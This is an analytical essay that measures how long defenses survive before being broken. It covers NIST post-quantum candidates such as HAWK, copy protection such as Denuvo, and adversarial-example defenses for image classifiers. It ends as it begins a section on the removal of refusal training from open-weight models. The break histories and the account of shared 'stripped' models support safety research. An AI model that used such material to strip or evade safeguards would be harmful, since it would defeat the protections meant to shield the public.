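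A scheme that has long gone unbroken can also weaken gradually. Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme built on an idea from 1978, was among the 36 unbroken submissions in Bernstein's count. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, reviewed five new lines of attack on the McEliece family in August 2026. Most would take more than 2<sup>256</sup> operations against Classic McEliece's parameters, and the most worrying one relied on a conjecture that nobody had tested from start to finish. By October, Ivezic (2026), in *Classic McEliece*, reported new estimates that recovering a key would take less computation than the scheme's claimed security level implies, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency advised against new deployments. No practical attack exists. The estimates contradict the designers' claim, but under Bernstein's rule the scheme is broken only if the attack takes less computation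 than finding an AES-128 key.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards, have also been weakened slightly but not broken. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), a theoretical quantum attack published in December 2026 targets the kind of mathematics they use but leaves both standards secure. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reported separate weaknesses the same month, which do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

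### NIST's signature contest since 2023

By 2022 NIST was preparing three new signature standards. Two were based on lattices, so NIST invited proposals for alternatives in case lattices turned out to be weak, and it received 50 by June 2023. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, explain that NIST accepted the 40 that were complete and deliberately ignored security at that stage. The 40 are therefore a starting group that was not filtered for security, much like the 69 of 2017.

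Attacks began immediately, and *Battle Report (first 30 hours, Add'l Sigs Round 1)* (Apon, 2023), a summary of the claimed results, was circulating by 18 July 2023. NIST cut the candidates to 14 schemes in October 2024 and to nine in May 2026. HAWK's withdrawal in July 2026 left eight.

The number of schemes fell from 40 to 14 to 9, but most of those that left were not necessarily broken, so the counts are not a survival curve.

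| Period | Submissions or schemes that left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, to October 2024 | 25 | NIST gave no detailed reasons |
| Round 2, to May 2026 | 5 | Two weakened by attacks and outperformed, three outperformed |
| Round 3, to October 2026 | 1 | Broken |

The first row lists 25 schemes, not 26, because one of the 14 second-round schemes, Mirath, merged two of the original submissions. Alagic and colleagues explain why NIST kept the schemes it did, but say they don't give detailed reasons for the rejections. NIST's reports therefore support a firm count of broken schemes only from round 2 onwards. Counting all 25 schemes dropped before then as broken would greatly overstate the failure rate. Treating them as ordinary censored cases would understate it, because security was NIST's first criterion and NIST was most likely to drop the weakest schemes.

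The reasons for eliminations are clearer in round 2. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) summarizes NIST's explanations. An attack forced the designers of CROSS to change its parameters, and NIST decided that its modest performance advantage did not justify relying on a new mathematical problem. Another attack reduced the security of LESS by 12 to 24 bits, making it about 4,000 to 17 million times easier to break, but LESS was also slow and had very large keys. Mirath, PERK and RYDE lost to better schemes of the same type.

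Some schemes stayed in the contest despite being partly broken. SNOVA is a compact relative of UOV, a signature design that cryptographers have studied for 25 years without breaking it. SNOVA adds structure to shrink UOV's huge public keys. Attackers broke some of SNOVA's parameter sets in round 1, the designers chose new ones, and a second attack affected some of those. NIST kept SNOVA because the parameter sets that survived had the smallest keys in the UOV family. After another attack in 2026, Wiggers, who maintains a public comparison of the candidates, marked six more parameter sets as broken. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still listed SNOVA as a candidate in October.

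HAWK is the only one of the 14 that has clearly been broken. Its designers published it in December 2022, and NIST liked its speed and small signatures. But in 2024 NIST warned that HAWK's security arguments used less-studied elements than those of Falcon, a similar scheme it had already chosen as a standard. When NIST promoted HAWK again in May 2026, it asked for more analysis of those elements.

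It got two answers within eleven weeks. In June, four researchers proposed an efficient attack that relied on four unproven assumptions, but they did not claim that HAWK was broken. Saarinen tried to implement the attack and concluded ten days later that one assumption was false. His test version succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 at twice that size. On 28 July, Straznickas and Weis (2026) published a different attack, which Anthropic's AI had largely found, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's designers confirmed this attack and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

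The full demonstration covered only HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, and took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For the real versions, the designers agreed that the attack roughly halves the block size, which largely determines how much computation a lattice attack needs. A common rule of thumb estimates this at 2<sup>0.292 × block size</sup> operations, so halving the block size reduces 2<sup>128</sup> operations to about 2<sup>64</sup>. That is still a lot of computation, but it is far below the minimum NIST requires.

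HAWK therefore lasted 43 months from publication and 75 days from its last promotion. It fits both of Bernstein's explanations, because NIST picked it for its performance and then asked people to attack it.

The monthly break rate for the 14 second-round schemes depends heavily on what counts as a break. The schemes spent about 300 scheme-months under test between October 2024 and October 2026. Counting only HAWK gives a rate of about 0.3 percent a month. Bernstein's rule might add SNOVA, LESS and CROSS, because a scheme that only just met the minimum security level can fall below it after losing a few bits. Four breaks would mean a rate of about 1.4 percent. The later rate from the 2017 contest, 0.5 percent, lies within that range. The round 1 rate of 2.8 percent would have produced about eight breaks in the same two years, well above the four at most seen here. The Quantum Insider's *NIST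 Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* reports that the third round should last about two years, so the remaining eight schemes face much more testing before NIST decides.

Researchers still break new designs as quickly as before. China opened its own contest for next-generation ciphers in September 2026, and *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second day. An AI-assisted search had found software bugs in the candidates the day before, but these would not count under Bernstein's rule because they are faults in the code.

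## Copy protection on films and games

A protected film is scrambled on the disc, and the customer's player must hold a key that unscrambles it. Copy protection therefore can't withhold the key from an attacker the way users of a cipher can. It can only hide the key, or the code that checks whether the customer has paid, well enough that finding it takes a long time.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position. The file contains both whatever the model learned about a dangerous subject and the effects of the training that makes it refuse to discuss it. Copy protection is therefore a closer comparison than ciphers for such models, although game companies have one advantage. As Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explains, games with Denuvo's protection have to contact the company's servers from time to time, so part of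 the protection stays out of the customer's reach, whereas a downloaded model can run without contacting any server.

### Discs, cables and music files

Film, music and electronics companies introduced several protection systems between 1996 and 2006, and all of them failed in public.

| System | What it protected | Introduced | First public break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | DVDs | Late 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years |
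| HDCP | Video sent over a cable to a screen | February 2000 | 2001 on paper, September 2010 in full | Under 2 years, or 10 years 7 months |
| SDMI watermarks | Digital music | September 2000, as a public challenge | October 2000 | About 3 weeks |
| AACS | HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | Spring 2006 | December 2006 | About 8 months |

HDCP has two intervals because cryptographers described how to work out its master key in 2001, but nobody published the key until 2010. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that year that the key was genuine. The 2001 paper was correct, so the shorter interval is the better measure of how long the design withstood expert scrutiny, while the longer one is a better guide to when HDCP stopped protecting anything.

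The SDMI figure comes from a test held before release. The Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, invited the public to remove inaudible marks from music samples within about three weeks. A team that included the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reported that it had defeated all four marking methods. The team withdrew its paper from a conference in April 2001 after the recording industry threatened legal action, and presented it that August. Dating the break from the paper's presentation would add ten months to the interval.

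The first attack on AACS, in December 2006, needed a separate key for each film. In February 2007 someone published a key that opened every disc released up to then. The companies behind AACS had designed the system so that keys could be replaced, and discs released from May 2007 used a new key that the old attack didn't reveal. However, players still stored the key in the same way, and attackers had it about a week before those discs reached the shops.

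### Renewing the protection with each game

Denuvo has had much more success with renewal, because it changes the protection itself and puts the latest version into each new game. For some years, pirates who had cracked one game had to do most of the work again for the next. After the group 3DM had begun cracking individual games, Kotaku Australia still wrote that "Denuvo as a whole remains uncracked".

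Tom's Hardware's history gives approximate lifetimes for successive versions.

| Version | How long it held |
|---|---|
| First version, 2014 | About a month |
| Upgraded version | About a year and a half, with release-day cracks common by 2017 |
| Version with an extra layer of disguised code, about 2018 | Weeks or months per game, until a full crack in 2019 |
| Versions from 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked until a general bypass appeared in December 2025 |

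These boundaries are approximate. Techdirt reported that pirates were already cracking some games by August 2016. Individual games sometimes lasted much longer or shorter than was usual for their version of the copy protection.

In October 2017, Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, called Denuvo probably the best copy protection system for games, but wrote that pirates regularly cracked it within a day. He expected a new version to give publishers more time, and it did. In November 2018, TorrentFreak (2018) reported that a cracking group had needed 13 days to crack *Dragon Quest XI*, which is still a short time but much better for a publisher than one day.

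The long period after 2020 with few cracks is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that apparently only two people were trying to crack Denuvo in those years, one after the other. Denuvo's newer versions may have been much stronger, or two people may not have had time to crack more than a few games, and the record of cracks is consistent with both explanations.

### How long games stayed uncracked

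The best measurements come from *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, a paper by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina. It covers 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Mein-MMO's *„20 Percent“* gives three points on the survival curve. The hazards in the last column follow from these points if the rate is constant between them and "just over a year" means 12.5 months.

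| Age | Share of games still uncracked | Hazard since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 75% | 0.18 per month |
| 5 months | 50% | 0.12 per month |
| Just over a year | 25% | 0.09 per month |

Pirates cracked these games faster than cryptographers broke the submissions to NIST's 2017 contest, where the hazard was about 0.028 per month in the first round and 0.005 afterwards. The hazard for games was about six times as high early on and nearly 20 times as high later.

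The hazard also fell much less with age for games than for ciphers. A constant hazard with the same five-month median would leave 80 percent of games uncracked after seven weeks and 18 percent after 12.5 months, fairly close to the reported 75 and 25 percent. A game that had lasted five months was only slightly safer than a new one, whereas a cipher that had survived a year of public attack was much safer than a new one.

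Even this modest fall may only reflect the mix of games in the sample. Pirates often cracked the games from 2017 within days, but they left most of the games from after 2020 alone for a long time.

Mein-MMO does not report whether Volckmann treated games still uncracked when his record ended as censored. This matters most for the last row, because a game released in December 2022 could not have been observed for a year by the end of that month.

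Volckmann also looked for traits that made a game more likely to be cracked early, and found none. Games that were more expensive or had better user ratings were not cracked faster, according to heise online's *Games*, and Mein-MMO reports that genre and publisher made no difference either. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds the condition that cracking groups have to be interested in the game at all.

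This result is surprising, since pirates might be expected to go after the most popular games first. One possible explanation is that how soon a game was cracked depended mostly on which version of the protection it carried and who was cracking games at the time. The history of the versions fits this explanation, but the press accounts of the study do not report a test of it. If it is correct, a game's release date would be more useful to a forecaster than any feature of the game itself.

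### Protection that only has to last three months

Volckmann mainly wanted to know how much money a crack costs the publisher. Most publishers keep their sales figures secret, so he estimated them. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined the number of new user reviews on Steam with the average number of active players, using player counts only for single-player games. He then compared how these figures declined with and without a crack.

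The cost depends heavily on timing. App2Top reports the estimates at three points.

| When pirates crack the game | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Nearly zero |

A late crack costs the publisher little because few sales remain. KitGuru reports that a crack reduced revenue by about 19 percent in each week after it appeared. If that proportion held throughout, a crack at six weeks that reduced total revenue by 5 percent would have appeared with about a quarter of the game's revenue still to come.

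The press accounts differ on some figures. Heise online gives an average loss of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first twelve weeks. Mein-MMO describes the difference as minimal after 28 days, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 5 percent at six weeks. All report that the loss is largest at release and close to zero after three months.

The method estimates sales from reviews and player counts, which are only a rough guide, and player counts include people who bought the game weeks earlier. A game's traits did not predict when pirates would crack it, which makes the comparison more reliable. If pirates had cracked the best-selling games first, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the crack with the effect of popularity. But the sample includes only games whose publishers paid for protection, presumably because they expected piracy to hurt sales, so the 20 percent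 figure may be too high for other games.

A defense's useful lifetime is the period during which a break would still do significant harm, which for these games is about twelve weeks. Denuvo's head, Blaukovitsch, gave a shorter period in a statement quoted by DSOGaming, warning of potentially huge losses if pirates crack a game within 14 days of release. The statement accompanied research by Denuvo's parent company, Irdeto, that found 12 percent of illegal downloads took place within a day of the cracked copy's appearance. Irdeto sells copy protection, so its figures deserve some caution, but Volckmann's independent estimates also suggest that earlier cracks do more harm.

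Combining his survival figures with his loss figures shows how much a short-lived defense can be worth. Suppose that cracks are spread evenly between the reported ages and that the loss falls in a straight line between the reported points. A quarter of the games fall in the first seven weeks, with an average loss of about 11 percent. Roughly another tenth fall by the twelfth week, with an average loss of about 2 percent. The expected loss across all games is then

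0.25 × 11% + 0.10 × 2% ≈ 3%

Without protection, pirates could copy every game on the day of release, and the loss would be about 20 percent. Denuvo therefore prevented around 85 percent of that loss, even though half of the games were cracked within five months and three quarters within just over a year. This rough calculation leaves out Denuvo's fees and the sales lost to customers who refuse to buy games that use it.

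By the same reasoning, extending the protection beyond twelve weeks gains the publisher almost nothing, and Volckmann concluded that there is little reason to keep it for more than three months. Some publishers remove it early. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that the game's publisher removed it two months after launch. KitGuru found that most publishers that remove it wait about a year.

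A median lifetime of five months is therefore a success for a game's copy protection, but it would be far too short for a cipher that has to keep medical records private for decades. Whether it is long enough for an AI safeguard depends on how long the model behind it stays dangerous.

### Denuvo since December 2025

Volckmann's figures cover a period when cracking a game usually took a lot of work. That changed in December 2025, when a group published a way to get around Denuvo's protection without removing it from the game. According to tbreak, pirates went from spending months on a single game to using a technique they could repeat across many. In early 2026 they had copies of *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release and *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out.

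Kotaku's *Hackers Have Bypassed Denuvo DRM In Every Game* reports that a public list of Denuvo-protected games that pirates had yet to crack or bypass reached zero on 27 April 2026. The list covered single-player games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. Pirates keep the list themselves, and Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* treats the result as the hackers' claim.

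The bypass counts as a break of the whole system, since people could play new games without paying during the weeks the protection was meant to cover. It is less convenient than a traditional crack because users have to turn off some Windows security features, which exposes their computers to other attacks. Some well-known distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry such releases. Volckmann's estimate of a 20 percent loss comes from a period before this bypass existed, so the loss may be smaller when the pirated copy is riskier to use.

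Denuvo's protection system went about six years without a general break, from the full crack of 2019 to December 2025. The time individual new games lasted before being cracked fell from months or years to less than a day. A forecast based on the 2014–2022 survival curve would have been that about nine in ten new games would last at least two weeks, which would have been badly wrong in the spring of 2026.

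The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* reported that Irdeto had told TorrentFreak it was again working on updated versions of Denuvo for the affected games. The publisher 2K reportedly also added a check to several games, including *NBA 2K26*, that requires them to contact Denuvo's servers every 14 days. This puts part of the protection on a server that the attacker doesn't control, much as a provider keeps control of a hosted AI model.

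Opinions differ on whether this works. Tom's Hardware argues that the bypass cannot imitate the server's answer, so pirates would need a full crack to remove the check from the game. Notebookcheck expects the checks to have no effect on piracy and to cause trouble mainly for paying customers. Both could be partly right, because the people making full cracks were getting faster at the same time.

Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that one anonymous cracker released cracks for five games in a single day in September 2026. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) counts six games that day, including one by a second cracker returning after an absence. Most were old games, such as *Mortal Kombat 1* from 2023, whose publishers had little left to lose. Denuvo had more reason to worry about *Pragmata*, which the first cracker defeated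 in about a month, and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight*, which had barely gone on sale, because both were cracked well within the twelve weeks that matter.

Denuvo sued that cracker in a US federal court the same month over 26 games. Van der Sar believes it was the company's first such suit in the United States, and notes that the list of games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it. The suit may have scared off others. Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, reported that a group known for releasing bypasses had shut down, though other people continued to release cracks. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reported that by 28 November the company's requests for information had failed to identify the defendant, and that it planned to try internet providers and cryptocurrency services next.

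## Defenses of image classifiers against adversarial examples

Denuvo promised only to delay pirates. Researchers who defend image classifiers make a more exact claim, which outsiders can test directly. They set a limit, written ε, on how much an attacker may change an image, and claim that the classifier's answer stays right for every change within that limit. For a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y, the claim is

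f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the most common norm, the max-norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains this limit with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the usual limit is 0.3, so an attacker may brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, and a person can still read the digit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range, a change that is hard to see.

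No classifier meets the condition for every image, so designers report robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the condition holds. Because nobody can try every permitted change, designers run a program that searches for a harmful one and count the images on which the search fails. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a poor search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

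A re-evaluation tests the same defense with a better search for adversarial examples, under the same limit on how much the image can change, and compares the remaining accuracy with what the designers claimed. If they claimed 50 percent and 5 percent remains, the defense was already that weak when it was released.

### From distillation to the ICLR 2018 defenses

The first well-known failure was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each label. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015) reported that the method cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent. Eight months later, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner slightly adjusted the same attack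 and succeeded on 96.4 percent of images. The adjusted attack succeeded on 86 percent against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection. In August 2016 they reached 100 percent with new attacks, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed an improved variant.

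Since labeling altered images correctly was proving so hard, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors described in the first seven papers on the idea. Six performed much worse than believed even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner considered one detector "not completely broken". It checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same when parts of the network are switched off at random, and evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large, though still invisible.

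Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) carried out the next re-evaluation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They tested all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but came without proof. Six failed completely and one partly, while the other two kept the accuracy their designers had claimed. The results came out in February 2018, about three months after the submission deadline and before the conference met.

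In the table below, an image counts as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. For detectors, the "before" figure is for attackers who ignored the detector.

| Defense | Public since | Broken | Interval | Handled correctly before | Handled correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 months | Over 99% | 4% |
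| Detector: extra label for altered images | February 2017 | May 2017 | 3 months | 98.5% | 0% |
| Detector: random switching-off | March 2017 | May 2017 | 2 months | 96% | 2% |
| Detector: second classifier | April 2017 | May 2017 | 1 month | 98% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Autumn 2017 | February 2018 | About 3 months | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Autumn 2017 | February 2018 | About 3 months | Over 60% | 0% |
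| Random resizing and padding | Autumn 2017 | February 2018 | About 3 months | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Autumn 2017 | February 2018 | About 3 months | 46% | 9% |

Some designers had combined their defense with adversarial training, which both surviving defenses used. With adversarial training added, thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80 percent under attack, but a later attack reduced it to 30 percent, which is less than adversarial training achieves alone.

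### The re-tests of 2020 and 2022

These failures changed how designers tested their defenses. In 2017 almost none tried an adaptive attack, one built specifically against their own defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defenses were stronger, they picked thirteen from recent conferences, only one of each kind, and reported the results for all thirteen.

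All thirteen defenses failed. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. One of the defenses was for speech recognition. A different team had already broken another in July 2019, before the paper appeared in February 2020, so the paper's date is too late for that defense's first break.

Two years later, Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses of a newer type, which clean up each image or adjust the model to it before classifying it. This extra work makes them slow, requiring 2 to 518 times as much computation as the model alone. All nine were less accurate than originally reported.

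The next table counts from the month of the conference at which the designers presented each defense.

| Defense | Conference | Broken | Interval | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | June 2019 | February 2020 | 8 months | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | December 2019 | February 2020 | 2 months | 57% | 5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | April 2020 | February 2020 | Broken before the conference | 50% | 0.2% |
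| Mixup inference | April 2020 | February 2020 | Broken before the conference | 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | April 2020 | February 2020 | Broken before the conference | 30% | 11% |
| Closed-loop control | May 2021 | February 2022 | 9 months | 35% | 6% |
| Purification with a generative model | July 2021 | February 2022 | 7 months | 70% | 34% |
| Purification with extra images | October 2021 | February 2022 | 4 months | 64% | 58% |
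| Stable neural ODE | December 2021 | February 2022 | 2 months | 58% | 52% |

For the last two rows, the result depends on how large a shortfall counts as a break. If the threshold is a loss of ten percentage points, five of the nine defenses from 2022 broke. Another test is whether the defense improves on the underlying model. Five of the nine fail this test, since four made the model slightly weaker and one made no difference. Every one of the nine fails at least one test, and one fails both. Mixup inference also added little. It kept 44 percent accuracy, compared with 42.5 percent for the underlying model without it.

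### Seventy-two minutes of work

Measuring a defense's lifetime from its conference presentation can make it look shorter than it was, because many papers are online long before. Shan, Wenger and colleagues posted *Gotta Catch 'Em All* in April 2019 and presented it in November 2020. Their defense plants "honeypots" in the classifier, which are weaknesses that an attacker's search can easily find and a detector can easily recognize. Carlini broke the basic version in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* in September 2020, 17 months after the defense was first posted and two months before the conference.

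This case is also the best record of the effort a break takes, because Carlini filmed his screen from the moment he opened the code. According to the timestamps in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, he needed 44 minutes to set up and reproduce the designers' result. The first break came at 72 minutes and the final one at 142. The designers had reported a detection score of at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and his final attack reduced it to 0.02. He wrote that two and a half hours was "not an atypical amount of time" and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses had taken similarly long.

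The designers amended the honeypot defense for the final version of their paper, and Carlini did not test the amendment. In June 2021, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* reported evading the honeypot defense again, and the designers confirmed the result.

Carlini, who put in those hours, is one of the most experienced people in the field. By May 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He was surprised that so few others were breaking defenses, since hundreds of people had the skills. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to the next broken defense at a top security conference.

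Later defenses were broken about as quickly. AI-Guardian appeared at the security conference IEEE S&P in May 2023. By July, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) had shown that it made a classifier no more robust than an undefended one. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, following Carlini's instructions. In May 2024, two weeks before the next IEEE S&P, Carlini published a break of another defense that its designers were due to present there. Changing one line of their own test code reduced the defense's accuracy to zero. The designers repaired it twice, and each time another one-line change broke it again.

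The breaking of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense published in August 2024, is harder to date. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cut its accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories. The first version of their paper, from November 2024, had a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the defense's limit. One of the defense's designers found the bug, and the attackers published corrected results in February 2025. The defense lasted three months if counted to the first version and six if counted to the corrected one.

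### Why the designers' own tests were too weak

Most search programs change an image step by step, using the gradient to find the small change that would increase the classifier's error most. Some defenses make the gradient useless by adding randomness or abrupt jumps to the classifier's calculations. The search then gets stuck and finds nothing, although changes that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients", and all seven of the ICLR 2018 defenses that failed relied on it, in some cases unintentionally.

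Other designers stopped testing their defenses too soon. The ensemble-diversity team ran its attacks for only ten steps, and Tramèr and colleagues largely broke the defense by using more and larger steps. The random-resizing team dismissed a stronger test as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues found a feasible way to run it.

In early 2019 Carlini and many others published detailed guidelines for testing defenses, but the thirteen defenses of 2020 still failed in much the same ways as earlier ones. Several of the papers wrongly argued, at length, that obfuscated gradients did not explain their results. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often tested their defenses with an adaptive attack that had worked on someone else's, without changing it to fit their own.

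Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, suggests three causes. Testing a defense well is hard, particularly for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Expert reviewers are scarce, and with 50 to 100 defenses submitted to each major conference, some are bound to be accepted without an expert reading them. Finally, a researcher who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept papers about ideas that failed.

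I would put the most weight on incentives, if only because the other two should have eased as the field grew.

Reviewing has improved less than hoped, though. Reviewers for IEEE S&P 2024 accepted the defense paper despite its claimed accuracy of more than 60 percent on MNIST at a limit of 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing among ten digits, which gives 10 percent accuracy.

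Automated testing helps, but it can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack exposes. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defense. The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* kept 62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an attack built for that defense reduced its accuracy to 11 percent.

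### The defenses that held

Adversarial training has held up since 2017. The designer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Madry and colleagues, who developed the best-known version, reported 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks held to the usual limit on how much an image can be changed. Athalye and colleagues could not refute that figure in 2018, and Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered it only to 44 percent in 2020. The strongest variant that Croce and Hein tested, which used extra training data, fell from a reported 62.5 percent to 59.5 percent.

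These claims are modest, and the Madry model labels only 87 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for an ordinary network. Training against changes measured by one norm also gives only limited protection against changes measured by others. The second ICLR 2018 defense that survived, a related method, claimed 16 percent accuracy at half the usual limit on image changes, where the Madry approach achieves over 70 percent. It survived largely because its designers had tested it properly and reported a low accuracy.

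Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that, for a given share of images, no change within the limit can alter the answer. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between them. For one MNIST model, the proof guarantees at least 93.32 percent and AutoAttack measured 93.96 percent. A better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.64 points, unless the proof or the software contains a mistake. Another certified defense, randomized smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, often a thousand, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

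The guarantees are weaker on harder images. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. In February 2025 Zhang and colleagues still recognized only three approaches that work: adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing. They had hoped that *Ensemble everything everywhere* would be a fourth. Their assessment doesn't include attacks published later in 2025 or in 2026, but adversarial training had already lasted more than seven years, and new attacks can't invalidate a correct proof.

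An unbroken image-classifier defense offers much weaker protection than an unbroken cipher. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a talk to other researchers, Carlini gave rough figures for the difference. Cryptographers design for an attack success rate of 2<sup>−128</sup> and consider a cipher broken at 2<sup>−127</sup>. A machine-learning defense aims for a success rate of about one half and counts as broken when attacks always succeed. The Madry model misclassifies more than half of attacked images but is still considered unbroken because its designers never claimed it would do better.

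### The missing denominator

A survival curve for the whole field would need a list of all defenses, including those nobody has tested. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) came closest to compiling such a list in *AutoAdvExBench*, while building a test of whether AI systems can break defenses on their own. They found 1,652 papers that might describe a defense and narrowed them down to 211 that certainly did, differed from one another and came with code. They could get the code to run for only 46 papers. They also counted more than thirty published defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective.

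Thirty out of 1,652 is less than 2 percent, and thirty out of 211 is 14 percent. Neither figure is a usable failure rate, because most of the other defenses never faced a capable attacker. Counting only the defenses in attack papers gives a rate close to 100 percent, which is too high.

The ICLR 2018 group is more useful because Athalye and colleagues chose its defenses by a rule, and two of them survived. The other seven of the nine failed when they were about three months old, so the survival curve drops to 22 percent. It then stays flat for years, at least for adversarial training. The estimated chance of failure under Laplace's rule is 73 percent, with a 95 percent range from 44 to 93 percent. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with proofs, and counting those as survivors lowers the estimate to 62 percent.

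Croce and Hein's sample gives a much lower rate. They ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, and accuracy fell more than ten percentage points short of the claim for 13 of them, or 27 percent, and more than thirty points short for eight. All but one fell short by some amount. Part of the difference arises because many of the 49 were variants of adversarial training. AutoAttack is also weaker than an attack designed for a specific defense. The four groups of defenses from 2017 to 2022 are therefore a better guide to how a new kind of defense will fare when an expert attacks it. In those groups, 39 of 41 defenses fell short of their claims, and the two exceptions were both forms of adversarial training.

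The timing of these failures is much harder to use, because the breaks all date from a single paper. Six of the seven detector papers can be dated, and the nine detectors in them had been public for a combined 25 months when Carlini and Wagner evaded them all. That is 0.36 breaks per month, twice the early rate for Denuvo games and 13 times the rate in the first round of NIST's 2017 contest. If Carlini and Wagner's paper had come out six months later, the rate for the same detectors would have been 0.11 per month, lower than the early rate for the games.

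A defense's age did not indicate its strength either. The oldest of the thirteen defenses tested in 2020 had been public for at least 14 months, since a conference in December 2018, and it failed along with five that their designers had not yet presented. A cipher that survives a year in a NIST contest has usually been under expert attack for that year, whereas most of these defenses had never been seriously tested before.

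## Refusal training in open-weight models

Refusal training in open-weight models has been broken many times, whereas most image-classifier defenses went untested because hardly anyone gained by breaking them. Many people want a model that never declines a request, for harmless as well as harmful reasons. They have made and shared thousands of stripped models, which are copies with all or most of the refusals removed.

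### What refusal training leaves in place

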